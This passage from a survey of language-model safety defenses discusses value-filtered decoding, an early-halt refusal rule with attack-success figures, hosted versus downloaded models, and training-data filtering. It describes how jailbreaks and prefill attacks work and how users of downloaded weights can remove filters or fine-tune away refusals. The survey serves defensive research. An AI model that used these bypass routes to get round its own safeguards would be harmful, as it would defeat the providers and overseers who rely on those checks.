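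The third experiment varied the sampling settings and drew 12 answers per request, or 1,248 per model. The trained models never switched to a label to comply. This is encouraging, but 12 tries per request is far fewer than the 392 in the original sampling attack. If the true rate of switching were 0.2 percent for every request, the chance of seeing no switch in 1,248 samples would be 8 percent. An attacker making 392 tries would still have a 54 percent chance of getting at least one switch.

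### Checking the answer as the model writes it

A provider can also leave the model alone and control how it picks tokens. In Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues' (2026) *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, a small classifier reads the model's internal activations and estimates the probability $V_t$ that the finished answer will be safe, given the request and the text so far. The decoder may choose only tokens that keep this estimate at or above a threshold $c$:

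$$\pi_c(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}\{V_t\ge c\}}{Z_c}$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{V_t\ge c\}$ is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for any other, and $Z_c$ rescales the probabilities. The operation resembles top-k sampling or enforcing a required output format, except that it selects tokens by safety.

An advantage of the hard threshold is that it limits how often the filter interferes with answers that would have been safe anyway. If $p(x)$ is the model's unfiltered chance of answering request $x$ safely, the share of safe answers that the filter would disturb is at most

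$$\frac{c}{1-c}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1-p(x)}{p(x)}\right]$$

with the average taken over requests that led to safe answers. For a model that is safe 90 percent of the time on every request, a threshold of 0.5 gives a limit of 11 percent, and a threshold of 0.2 gives 2.8 percent. The proof assumes that $V_t$ is exact. For a classifier that makes mistakes, Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold using a separate collection of safe answers.

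On three sets of requests, filtering raised the share of harmless answers from 84 to 93.5 percent, from 76 to 93.5 percent and from 86 to 92.5 percent. The same Llama 3.1 model labeled the classifier's training data and judged the results, so the gains may partly reflect its particular standards.

These tests also included no attacker. A long harmful prefill could leave the filter with no token that meets the threshold. In practice the method draws a limited number of candidates and, if all fail, keeps the one with the highest estimate. A provider worried about attacks would do better to end the answer instead.

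In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) test a defense that ends an answer early. At each step, they average the logits of words that suggest compliance and subtract the average for words that suggest refusal. If the difference doesn't fall below zero within the first five tokens, meaning that refusal never became dominant, the system stops the model and gives a standard refusal.

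They tested this on four open-weight models under three kinds of prompt attack, with 60 harmful requests for each of the 12 combinations. The average attack success rate fell from 39.6 to 13.1 percent, but the benefit depended heavily on the kind of attack.

| Attack | Without the halt rule | With the halt rule |
|---|---|---|
| Request placed inside a fictional template | 57.9% | 3.3% |
| Optimized suffix | 43.8% | 18.8% |
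| Manipulation over several turns | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| All three | 39.6% | 13.1% |

The rule had no effect on the multi-turn attack for any model. It reduced the rate for suffixes on Mistral only slightly, from 56.7 to 53.3 percent.

The rule stopped none of the ordinary harmless requests. This is surprising, because a helpful answer has no obvious reason to lean toward refusal in its first five tokens. The result suggests that the score also reflects something other than refusal. When Park and colleagues put harmless requests into the same formats as the attacks, the rule wrongly stopped 46.0 percent of them. Adding a check on the logits before the first token reduced this to 12.6 percent.

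False alarms of this kind are a common problem for defenses that act during decoding. In *Calibrating Inference Time Alignment with Sequence-level Risk Accumulation*, Tan, Dong and colleagues (2026) try to reduce them by smoothing the risk estimate over the whole answer, so that a single alarming word doesn't trigger a refusal.

### Why a hosted service has the advantage

All of these safeguards require control of the program that runs the model. On a hosted service, the provider can read the original logits before applying a customer's settings, so a monitor can still use them even if the customer lowers the logits of refusal words to change the output. The halt rule needs more information than customers normally get. Park and colleagues found that even the 20 most likely tokens were not enough, but a provider has the full set.

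Anyone who downloads a model also controls the software that decodes its output. Removing a filter may be as simple as deleting a few lines of code or using different software, and the model will still work as before. Park and colleagues' threat model excludes attackers who tamper with the logits, and Rachidy and colleagues note that output filters are useful only for closed models.

Training is harder to remove because its effects are in the weights, but someone who has the weights can train them again. The model that Qi and colleagues taught to recover was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples, although attacks succeeded less often in several cases. A user can also avoid the new defense by running an earlier version that was published without it, since developers can't withdraw copies that people have downloaded.

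Another defense from Qi and colleagues works only if the defender controls the training. It is a fine-tuning objective that strongly discourages changes to the model's predictions for the first five tokens. After ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the Llama 2 chat model gave harmful answers 88.9 percent of the time. With the protected objective, the figure was 4.6 percent, and fine-tuning on harmless data still gave most of its usual benefit. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models can require this objective, but someone with a downloaded copy can use the ordinary one.

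A hosted service therefore has a real chance of stopping decoding attacks by combining training with monitors that customers can't remove. For downloaded models, such defenses mainly make attacks harder. That can still be worthwhile if it deters people with little skill, but only until someone publishes a copy of the model without the defenses.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

Developers can instead keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by removing documents about, for example, biological weapons from the base model's training text. An attacker could still force an agreeable opening or suppress a refusal, but the model would have less harmful information to output. Comparing the base and aligned versions wouldn't help the attacker either, because neither would have learned the missing material.

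In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on such text. By comparison, six updates had removed most of the Llama 2 chat model's refusals. The protection lasted more than ten times as long as that of existing methods applied after the initial training, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

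Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens did less damage to other abilities than filtering documents. Token filtering also had a greater effect on larger models. Their largest models needed about 7,000 times as much computation to reach a given level of performance on medical text as they would have without filtering. This is encouraging for larger models, although their largest was still far smaller than the leading open-weight models.

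O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt or that a search tool retrieved. A capable model might also work out some of the missing information from general science, and this risk presumably grows as models get better at reasoning. Developers have to filter the data before the most expensive stage of training, so they can't add this protection to an existing model. They also have to decide what to leave out, and much of biology and computer security is useful for both defense and attack.

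Ordinary attack tests also do not reliably show whether filtering has worked. OpenAI says in its 2025 model card for GPT-OSS that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data. The model still answered almost every ClearHarm request in Struppek and colleagues' prefill tests, but those tests didn't check whether the answers were correct. A model that lacks the knowledge can still write a confident, detailed answer, so only expert review or a test with known answers could show whether the attackers had gained anything.

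Many harmful requests need no rare knowledge. A model can write a threatening letter, a fraudulent email or hateful propaganda with the same language skills it uses for ordinary writing. Removing documents about those subjects from the training data would not remove this ability, so for such requests a downloaded model still depends on safety training that its user can undo.
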